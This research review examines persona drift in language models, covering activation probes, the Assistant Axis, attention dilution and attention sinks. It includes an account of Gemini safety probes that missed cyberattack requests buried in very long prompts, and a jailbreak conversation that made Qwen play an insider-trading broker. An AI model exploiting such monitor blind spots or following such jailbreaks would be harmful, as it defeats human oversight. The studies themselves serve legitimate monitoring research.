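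Sun and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether activations that encode a persona change over a conversation. They wrote 30 characters by hand, varying in formality, expertise, emotion and field, and gave each one to the model in a system prompt with a short backstory. Each character held four conversations on each of five topics, such as a hobby or financial advice, for a total of 600 conversations of 15 turns per model. In each conversation, they recorded one activation per turn, from the last token before the model began its reply.

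The researchers then tried to identify the character from the activation. They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks an activation from the right character above one from a wrong character. Guessing gives 0.5. A trained linear probe scored 0.972 in Llama, 0.733 in Qwen and 0.804 in Mistral. Looking up the most similar activations by cosine similarity scored 0.771, 0.556 and 0.574 in the same models. Projecting the activations onto ten directions derived from the probe before the lookup closed much of the gap. Projecting them onto the ten directions of greatest overall variance made the results slightly worse.

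Despite its title, the paper doesn't count against cosine scores for personas. These scores measure the angle between an activation and one chosen direction, whereas the failure it describes concerns the similarity between two whole activations, which also depends on everything unrelated to persona.

Sun and colleagues set three limits for changes over time before they saw the results. In the table below, "lift" is the gain in AUC from projecting onto ten directions before looking up similar activations. "Share" is the fraction of the activations' squared length that lies within ten fixed directions, which the researchers fitted to all turns together.

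| Change over turns 1 to 15 | Limit | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| Share (largest minus smallest) | 0.05 | 0.0071 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |
| AUC within the fixed directions | 0.03 | 0.942 to 0.871 | 0.643 to 0.643 | 0.734 to 0.675 |

Llama narrowly failed the turn-invariance test on lift. The other two models passed, but this is little evidence of turn invariance because their lift was already about zero at turn 1 (−0.005 and −0.003), so they had none to lose in later turns.

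All three models passed the test on share, but the limit was too loose to be useful. Llama's share fell steadily, by roughly 18% of its value according to the researchers. It must therefore have started near 0.04, so it could have fallen to zero without exceeding the limit of 0.05. If the norms stayed level, losing 18% of the squared length shortens that part of the activation by about 9%, which is enough to matter for a raw projection. But some of that part may be common to all 30 characters, so the decrease may not reflect a loss of persona.

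The last row is the most relevant to drift. In Llama and Mistral, the characters became harder to tell apart as the conversations went on, and both models clearly exceeded the limit. A weakening persona could explain this, but so could a generic length effect, since the system prompt gets farther away with every turn. Sun and colleagues had no equally long conversations with other content for comparison, and they didn't test whether the models' behavior became less distinctive. If turn invariance failed, they planned to run a small extra experiment measuring activations right after the system prompt, before any user message. They never ran it because they judged that Llama's narrow failure didn't meet the condition.

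They fitted their fixed directions to activations from all turns, so the directions suit late turns as well as early ones. Lu and colleagues built the Assistant Axis entirely from replies near the start of a context, so applying it to late turns is a harder test of a fixed direction.

### Which token to measure

A big advantage of measuring at the last token before a reply is that it is usually the same token every turn, because it belongs to the marker that opens the Assistant's turn. When researchers average over the reply instead, shorter replies or fewer bulleted lists can change the score by changing the mix of tokens. The disadvantage of the last token before the reply is that the model hasn't written any of the reply yet, so the measurement misses any change of character within it.

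The exact token at which researchers measure activations can greatly affect the result. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, studied how Qwen3-4B chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. The direction that encoded the time horizon was unstable across the prompt until the boundary between the user's turn and the Assistant's. At the first token of that boundary, activations for the two preferences overlapped heavily, but three tokens later they were cleanly separate. A researcher who measured at that first token would have concluded that the model had no clear preference yet.

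A direction that works at one kind of token may not work at another, although the evidence here comes from single-turn prompts and concerns time preference rather than persona. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over replies both when they built the axis and when they scored conversations. Anyone applying their axis to the last token before each reply would first need to check that it separates characters there.

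### Probes that learned from short text

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the clearest failure of an activation measurement on long inputs. The team trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The attack prompts in training had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For long tests, they put harmful requests before, after or between large bodies of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

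A probe of this kind scores every token and then has to combine the scores into one number, which is called pooling. With token scores s₁ to sₙ, the three basic methods are:

mean: (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

softmax: a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ

maximum: the largest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

The softmax weights a₁ to aₙ sum to one, as in an attention head, and the probe learns which tokens should get more weight. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 8, all other tokens score −1, and a probe raises an alarm when the mean score is above 0. The mean is 3.5 in a 100-token prompt but −0.55 in a 1,000-token prompt, so the probe misses the attack in the longer prompt.

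Softmax pooling keeps the score high up to longer context lengths. If each harmful token gets about 400 times the weight of a harmless one, the pooled score is still 7.6 with 1,000 tokens. But the combined weight of 900,000 harmless tokens exceeds that of the 50 harmful ones, and the score falls to −0.8.

The maximum stays at 8 however long the text gets, but it is more likely to cause a false alarm on longer texts. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above 0 by accident, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time.

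Kramár and colleagues' results follow this pattern closely. Every probe in the table except the one in the last row was trained on short text.

| Probe | Pooling in the test | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear | Maximum of a running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | Softmax | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
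| Attention | Maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention with sliding window | Highest 10-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, long-text training | Softmax | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The worst maximum-type probe flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average worked much better, because a single stray token can't trigger the probe and the window doesn't grow with the text. Training on long text also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much, because activations for up to a million tokens per prompt don't fit in the chips' memory.

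The two linear rows are the most informative for persona research. Both use a direction trained on averages over short prompts, and they differ only in the pooling used at test time. Changing the pooling cut the miss rate from 99.1% to 1.7%, so harmful requests in very long prompts still stood out along the direction, but averaging had hidden them. The study gives little reason to think that directions in activation space stop working in long contexts.

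A persona score also averages only over the model's latest reply, so a long history doesn't dilute it, but a long reply can. Suppose tokens in character score 40, and the model slips out of character for 50 tokens that score 10. In a reply of 100 tokens the average falls to 25, but in one of 2,000 tokens it falls only to 39.25. Mean pooling would then hide real drift, the opposite of the error that concerns us here.

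Kramár and colleagues chose the alarm threshold for each probe on short prompts, and for several probes it was badly wrong on long ones. Lu and colleagues likewise set the minimum for activation capping using replies to single questions. A cutoff that separates characters well in short exchanges may still be wrong at turn 100.

*DIAL* (2026) gives more direct evidence that an intervention learned from single-turn replies can weaken later in a conversation. The intervention changes the activations at every token so that the replies express a chosen concept. When the researchers joined ten requests into one conversation and kept every reply in the context, the quality score over turns 2 to 10 was 0.65 lower than when they made the same requests separately. They then trained a version with one to four unrelated turns before half of the training requests. Its score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49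 for all ten turns, while the original's fell to 0.75 by turn 10.

Unrelated turns were enough to fix the problem, so the original method probably worked poorly after earlier conversation on any topic. The Assistant Axis also comes from single-turn replies. Building a second version from replies that follow a few unrelated turns would show whether the axis has the same weakness.

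## How the influence of early text fades as a conversation grows

Every later token can attend to a system prompt at the start of the context, but chatbots often follow the prompt less closely late in a conversation than at the beginning. A common explanation is attention dilution, in which a fixed total of attention is spread over more and more text, leaving less for the prompt. Dilution might also explain persona drift, but only if some early text in the conversation keeps the model in character.

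### The share of attention a prompt can keep

If an attention head spreads its attention evenly over the context, a prompt of P tokens followed by t more tokens receives

share = P / (P + t)

A 200-token prompt receives half of the attention after 200 more tokens and a quarter after 600 more. Its share falls steeply at first and then more slowly. The share depends only on the number of tokens, not on the number of turns or their content.

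Attention heads rarely attend evenly to all tokens. If each prompt token gets w times the weight of any other token, the prompt's share of attention becomes wP / (wP + t). The table compares even attention with w = 20, which occurs when a head scores prompt tokens about 3 points higher than the rest, since e³ is about 20.

| Tokens after a 200-token prompt | Even attention | Prompt tokens weighted 20 times |
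|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 95% |
| 1,800 | 10% | 69% |
| 3,800 | 5% | 51% |
| 19,800 | 1% | 17% |
| 199,800 | 0.1% | 2% |

Later tokens eventually outweigh any fixed preference for the prompt, but the score advantage needed to prevent this grows slowly. To keep half of its attention on the prompt after 199,800 tokens, a head would need a w of about 1,000, which is a score advantage of only 6.9. Trained models produce larger score gaps than that, so we can't use the formula to determine how much a real model's attention to its prompt declines.

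### Instruction drift and falling attention

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced the attention account of drift in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French, and had the copies talk to each other for eight rounds. To test one copy at a given round, they replaced the other copy's message with a fixed question and scored the answer with a short program, such as one that estimates how likely the answer is to be in French.

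Across 200 random pairs of prompts, a copy of the Llama 2 70B chat model talking to another copy followed its own prompt less and less as the conversation went on. It also gradually began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it could only pick up from that copy's messages. Dilution could explain why its own prompt lost influence, but not why it began to follow the other one, so the content of the conversation must have contributed as well.

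To look for a cause, Li and colleagues tracked the share of one head's attention that went to the system prompt in the smaller Llama 2 7B over 12 conversations. The share stayed roughly level within each reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next.

If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, the prompt's share would fall during each reply as well as between replies. With a 200-token prompt and 100 tokens in every message and reply, the share would fall from 67% to 50% during the first reply and from 40% to 33% during the second. The drop from 50% to 40% between the replies is expected, because the user's whole message arrives at once. It is surprising that the measured share didn't also fall within each reply.

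The researchers offer a geometric explanation. In a simplified transformer without feed-forward blocks or normalization, the vectors of text the model writes stay inside the narrow cone that the prompt's vectors occupy, whereas a user's text can add new directions. This fits the plateaus and drops, but the argument is about where the vectors lie and doesn't derive the attention share.

Li and colleagues describe their finding as "merely the co-occurrence" of instruction drift and attention decay. Even the co-occurrence is loose, because they measured drift in one model and attention in another. They then tested the connection with an intervention called split-softmax, which replaces the prompt's share of attention, π, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to compensate. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%.

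Split-softmax made Llama 2 70B follow its system prompts better. For the same loss in exam accuracy, it worked at least as well overall as repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. Attention to the prompt therefore affects compliance, but this doesn't show that declining attention caused the drift, because extra attention might help whatever the reason for poor compliance. The timing also fits poorly with declining attention as the cause. Split-softmax increases attention to the prompt most when the prompt's share is small, so one would expect it to help most in late turns, but it did better than repetition early in the conversation and worse later.

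The benefit of split-softmax also seems to depend on the setting. In *HIPO*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested it on five newer models with at most 8 billion parameters. On requests that conflicted with the system prompt, compliance rose by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 in four models and fell by 0.06 in the fifth. These were single exchanges, so there was little dilution to undo.

Distance from the prompt probably explains only part of persona drift, because repeating the prompt later in a conversation doesn't stop it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), four models played students with ADHD in 28-turn conversations. Without any intervention, model judges' ratings of the symptoms in the students' messages fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a 54-point scale. Putting the full persona description back into the context at several points slowed the later decline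 by only 35% to 38%.

Each restored description lasted for only one reply, so a permanent copy might work better. But another kind of reminder, delivered in the same way, slowed the decline by 87%. It consisted of a few sentences naming the behaviors that had become too weak or too strong. Having the description nearby was evidently not enough to keep the models in character.

### Two prompts followed by the same text

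Early text can influence later activations through attention. Xiang (2026) measured this influence directly in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, for example one saying it was raining in Paris and one saying it was snowing, and followed both with the same Wikipedia passage. At each position in the passage, Xiang subtracted one run's residual stream from the other's. Since the passage was identical, any difference must have come from the prompts. If the model had written its own continuations, the two texts would soon have diverged, and the activations might have differed only because the recent text did.

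The difference shrank roughly as a power of the distance t from the prompt:

size of difference ∝ t^(−α)

With α = 1, the difference is a tenth as large at a token ten times as far from the prompt. The dilution formula behaves the same way once t is much larger than P. With α = 0.6, a quarter of the difference remains, and with α = 0.35, almost half. The table gives the exponents for two sizes of Pythia, a family of small research models, and for a small Qwen model, before and after training.

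| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, untrained | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Pythia 160M, trained | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Pythia 1B, untrained | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Pythia 1B, trained | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, untrained | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, trained | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Beyond the first few layers, trained models generally had exponents of about 0.55 to 0.7 and untrained ones about 0.2 to 0.5, so training makes the influence of a prompt fade faster. A late token can attend to the prompt itself or to tokens in between that have already absorbed something from it. Xiang calls the second route relay and attributes the difference to it. In the untrained Pythia 160M, relay accounted for 73% to 97% of the squared difference at late positions in every layer measured after the first, and it hardly faded. Relay began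 to weaken within roughly the first billion tokens of training.

Prompts that differed more started with a larger difference in activations, but that difference faded at about the same rate. In the last layer of the trained Pythia 160M, the exponent was 0.69 for prompts that differed by one word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences.

Xiang also proved an upper limit on the difference. In a model with L layers, it is at most

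C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where C depends on the model but not on the prompt or the distance. The proof assumes that attention scores are bounded and that activations don't come too close to zero before normalization, which held in the sequences Xiang checked. As t grows, dividing by t eventually outweighs any power of the logarithm, so the difference must shrink toward zero.

This limit is far too loose to be useful at realistic lengths. In a 12-layer model, the logarithmic factor alone is about 10¹⁴ at t = 1,000. The constant C also grows exponentially with the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. In the early layers of the trained Pythia 160M, that gap was typically 17 to 18, a factor of more than ten million. For a 200-token prompt, the limit would become informative only after billions of tokens. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the exponents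 measured in trained models. It also does not cover sliding-window attention, which half of the layers in Gemma 2 use.

### Whether the intervening text matters

Dilution alone should not depend on the content of the later text. To check this, Xiang replaced the Wikipedia passages with Wikipedia sentences in random order. In the untrained Pythia 160M, every exponent stayed within 0.01 of its value with the original passages. In the deep layers of the trained Pythia models, the prompt's influence faded more slowly when the text was shuffled. For prompts differing by one word, the exponent in the last layer of Pythia 1B fell from 0.60 to 0.48. At these rates, between the 16th and the 1,024th token after the prompt, the difference would shrink to about 8% of its size with coherent text and 14% with shuffled text.

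Xiang suggests that coherent text gives the deep layers something relevant and recent to attend to, but didn't test this. Whatever the reason, length alone explains only part of the fading in trained models. Scrambling a conversation also changes how fast the influence of its opening fades, which makes scrambled text harder to use as a neutral comparison.

A study of output probabilities also suggests that the influence of early text may not always fade completely. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had models write poems about animals, then recomputed the probability of each token under different prompts. Some prompts asked for a poem, while others presented the poem and asked for a rating. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap between the probabilities under a writing prompt and a rating prompt fell by about half from the 10th token to the 100th.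 In the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the effect of switching to a rating prompt also declined, but it did not converge to the effect of merely rewording the request. A hundred tokens is too short to tell whether the remaining effect would last through a long conversation.

Early text can also keep its influence by shaping the text that follows. Xiang let two small models write freely and tested whether a simple classifier could identify the prompt from a few recent tokens. By the 512th token, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre, but it still identified the prompt's language 81% to 84% of the time. When prompts in different languages were followed by the same text, the language difference faded from the activations much as other differences did. When the models wrote freely, the prompt set the language of the first sentences,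 and the models then followed the language of their own earlier text.

A style of speaking could persist in the same way. If a system prompt makes a model's first replies formal, those replies can make later ones more likely to be formal, even when the prompt has little direct influence left.

### Cancelling the dilution

Xiang then tested whether dilution actually causes the fading by adding a bonus to the attention score of each prompt token. For a token at position n, the bonus is

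log(n / P)

which multiplies the prompt's weight by n/P before the softmax rescales it. Under even attention, a 200-token prompt would normally have 10% of the attention after 1,800 more tokens and 1% after 19,800. With the bonus it has about 53% and 50%.

If dilution causes the fading, the bonus should bring the exponent close to zero. In the last measured layer of Pythia 160M, the bonus reduced the exponent from 0.35 to 0.06 before training and from 0.65 to 0.25 after training. Giving each head a separate bonus brought the trained model's exponent to −0.01. But it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at least 140%, so the modified model may no longer work the way the original did.

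The milder version has a better control. As a placebo, Xiang gave the same bonus to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt. The exponent in the trained model fell only to 0.53, compared with 0.25 when the bonus was on the prompt. The placebo should lower the exponent somewhat, because the text right after the prompt has already absorbed part of the prompt. Perplexity rose by fairly similar amounts, 10% for the placebo and 16% for the prompt. Together, these results are good evidence that dilution is a major cause of the fading in this model.

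The evidence about behavior is weaker. Xiang told the chat version of Qwen 2.5 0.5B to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. A half-strength bonus raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94%. But in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, a constant bonus of the same average size worked as well as one that grew with the context. The growing bonus again had no clear advantage over eight-turn conversations, although a small one would have been easy to miss with 32 conversations per condition. Extra attention helps a model follow an instruction, as Li and colleagues also found, but neither experiment shows that the benefit comes from reversing a decline over time.

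These results come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and contexts of about 2,000 tokens. Xiang measured the exponents only in models without chat training. The results also concern the whole activation rather than its component along a persona direction, so a persona score might not fall at the rate given by an exponent of 0.6.

### Attention sinks

Attention weights can be badly misleading, although measuring them would be simpler than comparing activations. Many models concentrate their attention on a token that carries hardly any information, known as an attention sink. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads.

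*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the first token's value vector as approximately zero, so attention to that token adds almost nothing to the head's output. The contribution can't be exactly zero, because Ruscio and colleagues found that traces of position reach later tokens through the first one.

Suppose the first token of a system prompt is an attention sink that receives 60% of a head's attention, while the rest of the prompt receives 10% and the conversation 30%. Later, the sink receives 63%, the rest of the prompt 5% and the conversation 32%. The prompt's total share has fallen only from 70% to 68%, but the part that carries the instructions has lost half of its attention. The opposite error is just as easy to make, because if only the sink lost attention, the prompt's share would fall without any loss of information.

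The position of the attention sink varies between models, so dropping the first token doesn't always remove it. *Attention Drift* (Eldenk, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) found the sink on the first token in Llama and on the second in Qwen. It found no sink in GPT-oss, which has a built-in way for a head to attend to nothing.

Chen and colleagues' results show that attention and behavior can be only loosely related. Their training method raised Qwen3 1.7B's compliance with conflicting system prompts from 0.56 to 0.70. In the heads they examined, the system prompt's share of attention just before the reply rose only from 82.2% to 82.7%. An attention sink may account for much of that share, since 64% of the attention went to the first fifth of the input. They caution that attention weights are not strict causal proof.

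Xiang found that for only a short period of Pythia 160M's training, attention weights on the prompt predicted how the prompt's influence faded. Before that period, the weights did not capture influence relayed through intermediate tokens, and afterward they were dominated by attention sinks. The fading appeared earlier in training than the sinks did, so sinks were not its original cause in this model.

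### Conversations without a system prompt

The fading influence of the system prompt is a good candidate explanation for why Sun and colleagues found 30 prompted characters harder to tell apart in later turns. It can't explain the falling persona scores that Lu and colleagues recorded, because those conversations had no system prompt.

Even with a system prompt, dilution would often raise the model's score on the Assistant Axis. A model prompted to play a ghost, for example, should return toward its default character as the prompt loses influence, so its score should rise. Dilution would lower the score only if the prompt had been helping to keep the model in the Assistant character.

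Without such a prompt, the default character comes mainly from the model's weights, which apply in full at every token however long the context is. The conversation might also support the character, most obviously through the model's own early replies, and that support could fade. But each turn adds a new reply. If users write 100 tokens per turn and the model writes 300, the model's replies make up 75% of the text after one turn and after 50. As long as the new replies are in character, they make up for the fading influence of the old ones. Out-of-character replies can carry that manner forward, as the French text did for Xiang's prompts, but something must first have pushed the model out of character.

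The markers that open the Assistant's turns don't fade away either. There is a new one immediately before every reply.

A default in the weights could also lose influence because the context provides evidence against it. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) examines a much simpler default, a model's tendency to guess tokens that are common in general. Models relied on this default less as coherent text accumulated, and the decline depended much more on the information in the text than on the number of tokens. When the researchers scrambled the tokens, the one model they tested this way still relied on the default heavily. When they spliced two articles together, reliance jumped at the splice and then declined again as the model read more of the second article.

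If a default character works similarly, we can treat each message as evidence about who is speaking. Suppose the weights set the odds at 1,000 to 1 for the Assistant over some other character, and each emotionally intense message halves those odds. After ten such messages, the odds are about even. Ten messages about recipes that suit both characters equally well would leave the odds at 1,000 to 1, however long the messages were. The change in the emotional conversation would therefore be a character shift rather than a generic length effect. However, word frequency is very different from a character, and nobody has shown that context overrides the two defaults in the same way.

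Dilution could even help a model return to the Assistant character. By turn 15, a disturbing message from turn 3 is early text, so its direct influence should have faded unless the user or the model kept bringing up the subject.

Lu and colleagues have some evidence that recent text matters most. They used embeddings of about 15,000 user messages to predict the persona score of the next reply. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variation in scores, but only 10% of the variation in how much the score changed from the previous reply. They conclude that the score depends mainly on the latest message and much less on the previous score.

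That conclusion may be too strong. The messages came from all four kinds of conversation, so the prediction could rely partly on distinguishing coding questions from therapy-like ones. Messages also tend to change as a conversation develops, so their content may partly correlate with the turn number. Adding the number of preceding tokens as a predictor would show whether length still matters among messages with similar content.

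## Persona scores recorded turn by turn in simulated conversations

The main evidence that persona scores fall in ordinary conversation comes from Lu and colleagues. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B talk to simulated users, and scored every reply on the Assistant Axis. In all three models, scores fell only slightly in coding conversations and much further in conversations about feelings or the nature of AI. Turn number alone can't explain the difference, since conversations in every domain ran for up to 15 turns, but the study doesn't rule out every effect of length.

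### The simulated users

Lu and colleagues wrote descriptions of 20 fictional users by hand, five for each of four domains: coding, writing, therapy-like conversation and philosophical discussion of AI. One is a graduate student struggling with perfectionism who turns to chatbots late at night, when no therapist is available. Another is a media artist who treats conversations with chatbots as collaborative world-building. The language model Kimi K2 generated 20 topics for each user, enough for 100 conversations per domain.

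The researchers had three different models play the user (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5), in case the results depended on one model's habits, and a person checked every transcript for naturalness. If each chatbot had all 400 conversations with each user model, there were 3,600 in total.

The user model's instructions affect how to interpret the curves. They limited nearly every message to two sentences, so the context must have consisted mostly of the chatbot's own replies. They also told the user model to continue when a topic ran out and to end the conversation only as a last resort, which should reduce the bias from satisfied users leaving early. Lu and colleagues analyzed about 15,000 user messages per chatbot. If these came from all 1,200 of a chatbot's conversations, the average conversation had 12 or 13 user messages, so most conversations probably ran close to the full length.

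A more problematic instruction had the user model play a human "for the purpose of evoking interesting persona behavior" in its partner. The wording was the same for every domain, but a conversation about machine consciousness offers more opportunity to do this than one about a failing unit test. Some of the decline may therefore come from simulated users who pressed harder with every turn. That would be an effect of content rather than length, and it would make the curves steeper than in real conversations.

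### Low starts and downward slopes

The broad pattern held for all three chatbots and all three user models, but the details varied. In Llama, philosophical conversations lowered the score more than therapy-like ones, and writing was the most stable domain. Gemma also drifted somewhat in writing conversations, which Lu and colleagues attribute to users asking for particular creative voices.

A persona score curve can end low because it fell during the conversation or because it started low. At turn 1, the context contains only one short message, so a low score there must come from what the user wrote or the kind of reply it calls for, not from conversation length. Nor is a low first score drift, since drift is a change across turns.

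The published descriptions do not make this distinction clearly. Lu and colleagues compare where the curves end up, while the AI company Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the research, writes that therapy-like and philosophical conversations made the model "steadily drift away" from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues are more precise about a second set of curves, measured along the direction in which the roles vary most, which is closely related to the Assistant Axis. Along that direction, scores in some therapy-like and philosophical conversations fell over time, while scores in others were low from the start. Scores in some writing conversations started low and then rose.

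The gap between two domains at the last turn therefore overstates the difference in drift. Suppose that between the first reply and turn 15, the coding score goes from 41 to 40 and the therapy score from 34 to 26. The scores end 14 points apart, but they were already 7 points apart in the first reply.

### What the comparison of domains rules out

The table shows what three simple explanations would predict for those two starting scores. The numbers are invented.

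| Explanation | Coding, turn 1 to turn 15 | Therapy, turn 1 to turn 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Length lowers every score by 2 points | 41 to 39 | 34 to 32 |
| Emotional messages become more intense | 41 to 41 | 34 to 26 |
| Length doubles the effect of every message | 41 to 40 | 34 to 26 |

If length lowered every score equally, the two curves would stay 7 points apart. But Lu and colleagues found that scores fell much further in therapy-like and philosophical conversations than in coding ones. A uniform length effect can therefore explain little more than the slight fall in the coding conversations, unless the coding messages became more practical over time and offset part of the effect.

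It is harder to dismiss the possibility that length amplifies the effect of each message. In the table, a reply would score 42 if the message had no effect. Each coding message lowers the score by 1 point at first and each emotional message by 8, and both effects grow steadily until they have doubled at turn 15:

score at turn t = 42 − effect × (1 + (t − 1) / 14)

The therapy score then falls by 8 points and the coding score by only 1, even though users keep sending the same kind of message and length has the same influence in both domains. This could happen if any long context weakened the model's default character, but the weakening showed only in emotional conversations and not in answers to coding questions. The four domains can't rule out such a general length effect, because none of them includes an emotional message after a long, neutral history.

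If this account is right, the domains with the lowest starting scores should also have the largest drops. The writing conversations whose scores started low and then rose don't fit, unless their users went from asking the model to write in a particular voice to asking for edits.

Conversations with the same number of turns can also differ in their number of tokens. Coding replies may be longer because they contain blocks of code. If so, an effect of token position would lower the coding scores most, which is the opposite of what Lu and colleagues found. But replies about consciousness can also be long, and their account of the experiment doesn't include token counts by domain. Late in a conversation, the layers of Gemma that attend only to recent tokens may no longer reach the opening messages, but this can't be the general explanation because the scores also fell in Qwen and Llama.

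Growing norms could also widen the gap between the curves. If coding scored 20 and therapy −20, a 10% increase in norm would move them to 22 and −22, adding only 4 points to a 40-point gap. Sun and colleagues reported no steady trend in norms over 15 turns large enough to explain their own results in three smaller models.

Lu and colleagues don't appear to have corrected their curves for norm or length. They mention no adjustment for norm, position or number of tokens in their account of the conversations, and no normalization or length control in the guide to their code, where one function computes a score from the activations, the axis and a layer number. They did take norms into account when steering the models, scaling the added vector to the average norm of activations in ordinary chats. They published the axes and some of the transcripts, so other researchers could recompute the scores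 for those transcripts with corrections.

### Predicting the score from the user's message

Lu and colleagues also examined which messages lead to low scores. In the regression described in the previous section, message embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) predicted the scores well, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but poorly predicted how much they changed from one reply to the next, with an R² of 0.10.

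The researchers took this as evidence that the previous score matters little, but we would expect a low R² for changes whenever users stick to one subject. Suppose that 55% of the variation in scores comes from differences between conversations, 10% from differences between messages within a conversation, and 35% from things the embedding misses. The embedding then explains 65% of the variation in scores. Subtracting one reply's score from the next removes the 55%, which is constant within a conversation. If the other two parts vary independently from turn to turn, each enters twice, once for each reply, so the changes have a variance of

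2 × (10 + 35) = 90

on the same scale. The latest message explains 10 of those 90, or 11%.

These invented figures come close to the published results even though no score in them influences the next. But scores that carried over strongly from one reply to the next could also produce such results, because the subject of a conversation would still predict the general level of its scores. The researchers could distinguish these two cases by including the previous score in the regression.

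The R² for changes also can't show whether length has a cumulative effect. If length lowered the score by exactly 1 point every turn, every change would include the same −1. That constant adds no variation for the messages to explain, so R² would be the same with or without it.

The R² for the scores themselves is more informative. A generic length effect lowers all conversations equally at a given turn, so a message could predict it only by being typical of early or late turns. Some messages are, since an opening request rarely resembles a tenth follow-up question. But this seems unlikely to produce an R² above 0.5, especially when the domains differ so much at the same turn. Length could still account for part of the 23% to 47% of variance that the messages don't explain.

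Lu and colleagues then grouped similar messages and identified which groups preceded the highest and lowest scores. Scores were high after requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits and practical advice. They were low after emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its experiences, pressure to reflect on its own nature, and requests for writing in a particular voice. One user in the last group wanted a text to feel rougher and more ironic, with a hint of spiritualism. A good Assistant should fulfill such a request, yet replies to requests of this kind score low. The scores therefore seem to depend on the style of a reply as well as on the model's persona.

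### A score that recovered

One of the published conversations began with a jailbreak, a message designed to get around a model's safety training, that told Qwen 3 32B to be an information broker who helps people with insider trading. The score started far from the Assistant range. It fell when the user asked about the broker's background, which Qwen had to invent, and rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should research investments. After enough explanations, it reached the Assistant range. The user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, and Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

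The score was no lower at the end of the conversation than at the start, so any downward effect of length must have been smaller than the upward effect of the questions. Length may also have helped the score recover. The jailbreak came early in the conversation, so attention dilution should have weakened its influence as the context grew, bringing the model back toward its default character. But dilution can't explain why the score fell after one question and rose after another, since the context only gets longer.

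The refusals suggest that the recovery was more than a measurement artifact, because the model's behavior changed along with its score. However, the passport question was a different kind of request, and a model playing an insider trader might have refused it just as often at turn 2.

Lu and colleagues replayed this conversation with the same user messages and activation capping, their method for keeping the score above a minimum. The initial drop disappeared. In Qwen, they capped layers 46 to 53 but took the scores in these case studies from the middle layer, layer 32. Activations at layer 32 depend only on the layers below it, so capping higher layers can affect them only by changing the words the model writes, which the lower layers then process. If they also scored the replay at layer 32, the score must have stayed high because the replies contained different text.

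This makes it less likely that position caused the original low score, but we still can't tell whether the score was tracking character or style, because both change when a model stops playing a criminal.

### Separating character from style

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) re-measures another of these conversations, in which a user comes to believe that Qwen 3 32B is conscious. The replies' scores again drifted away from the Assistant end. Beckmann and Butlin then capped the activations only while the model was writing, which kept the replies close to the Assistant end. The scores of the user's messages were nearly identical with and without capping.

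Beckmann and Butlin infer that the model uses the axis to represent the user during the user's turns and returns to its own persona when it replies. Because capping changes the replies but not the user's messages, the result also fits a simpler account in which the score mostly reflects whatever text the model is processing. On either account, an average over a whole conversation would mix the model's character with the user's. Lu and colleagues avoided this when they plotted the four domains by averaging only over replies.

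Other evidence also suggests that the axis responds to kinds of text. *Many Are My Names* (2026) constructs a similar direction by comparing a model's activations as the Assistant with its activations in role-play, but treats it as a measurement scale rather than as the single correct Assistant direction. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features that push the model toward narrative. Features active in ordinary stories moved activations along the axis in the same direction as features active in role-play. A therapy-like reply full of imagery might therefore score low partly because it resembles a story.

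Style can't fully explain shifts in persona activations, though. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) includes a small test in which a model processed identical tokens under two persona conditions, and its internal representation still shifted toward the target persona. In the same study, this shift could persist when the quality of the text had degraded, so activations and visible character don't always change together.

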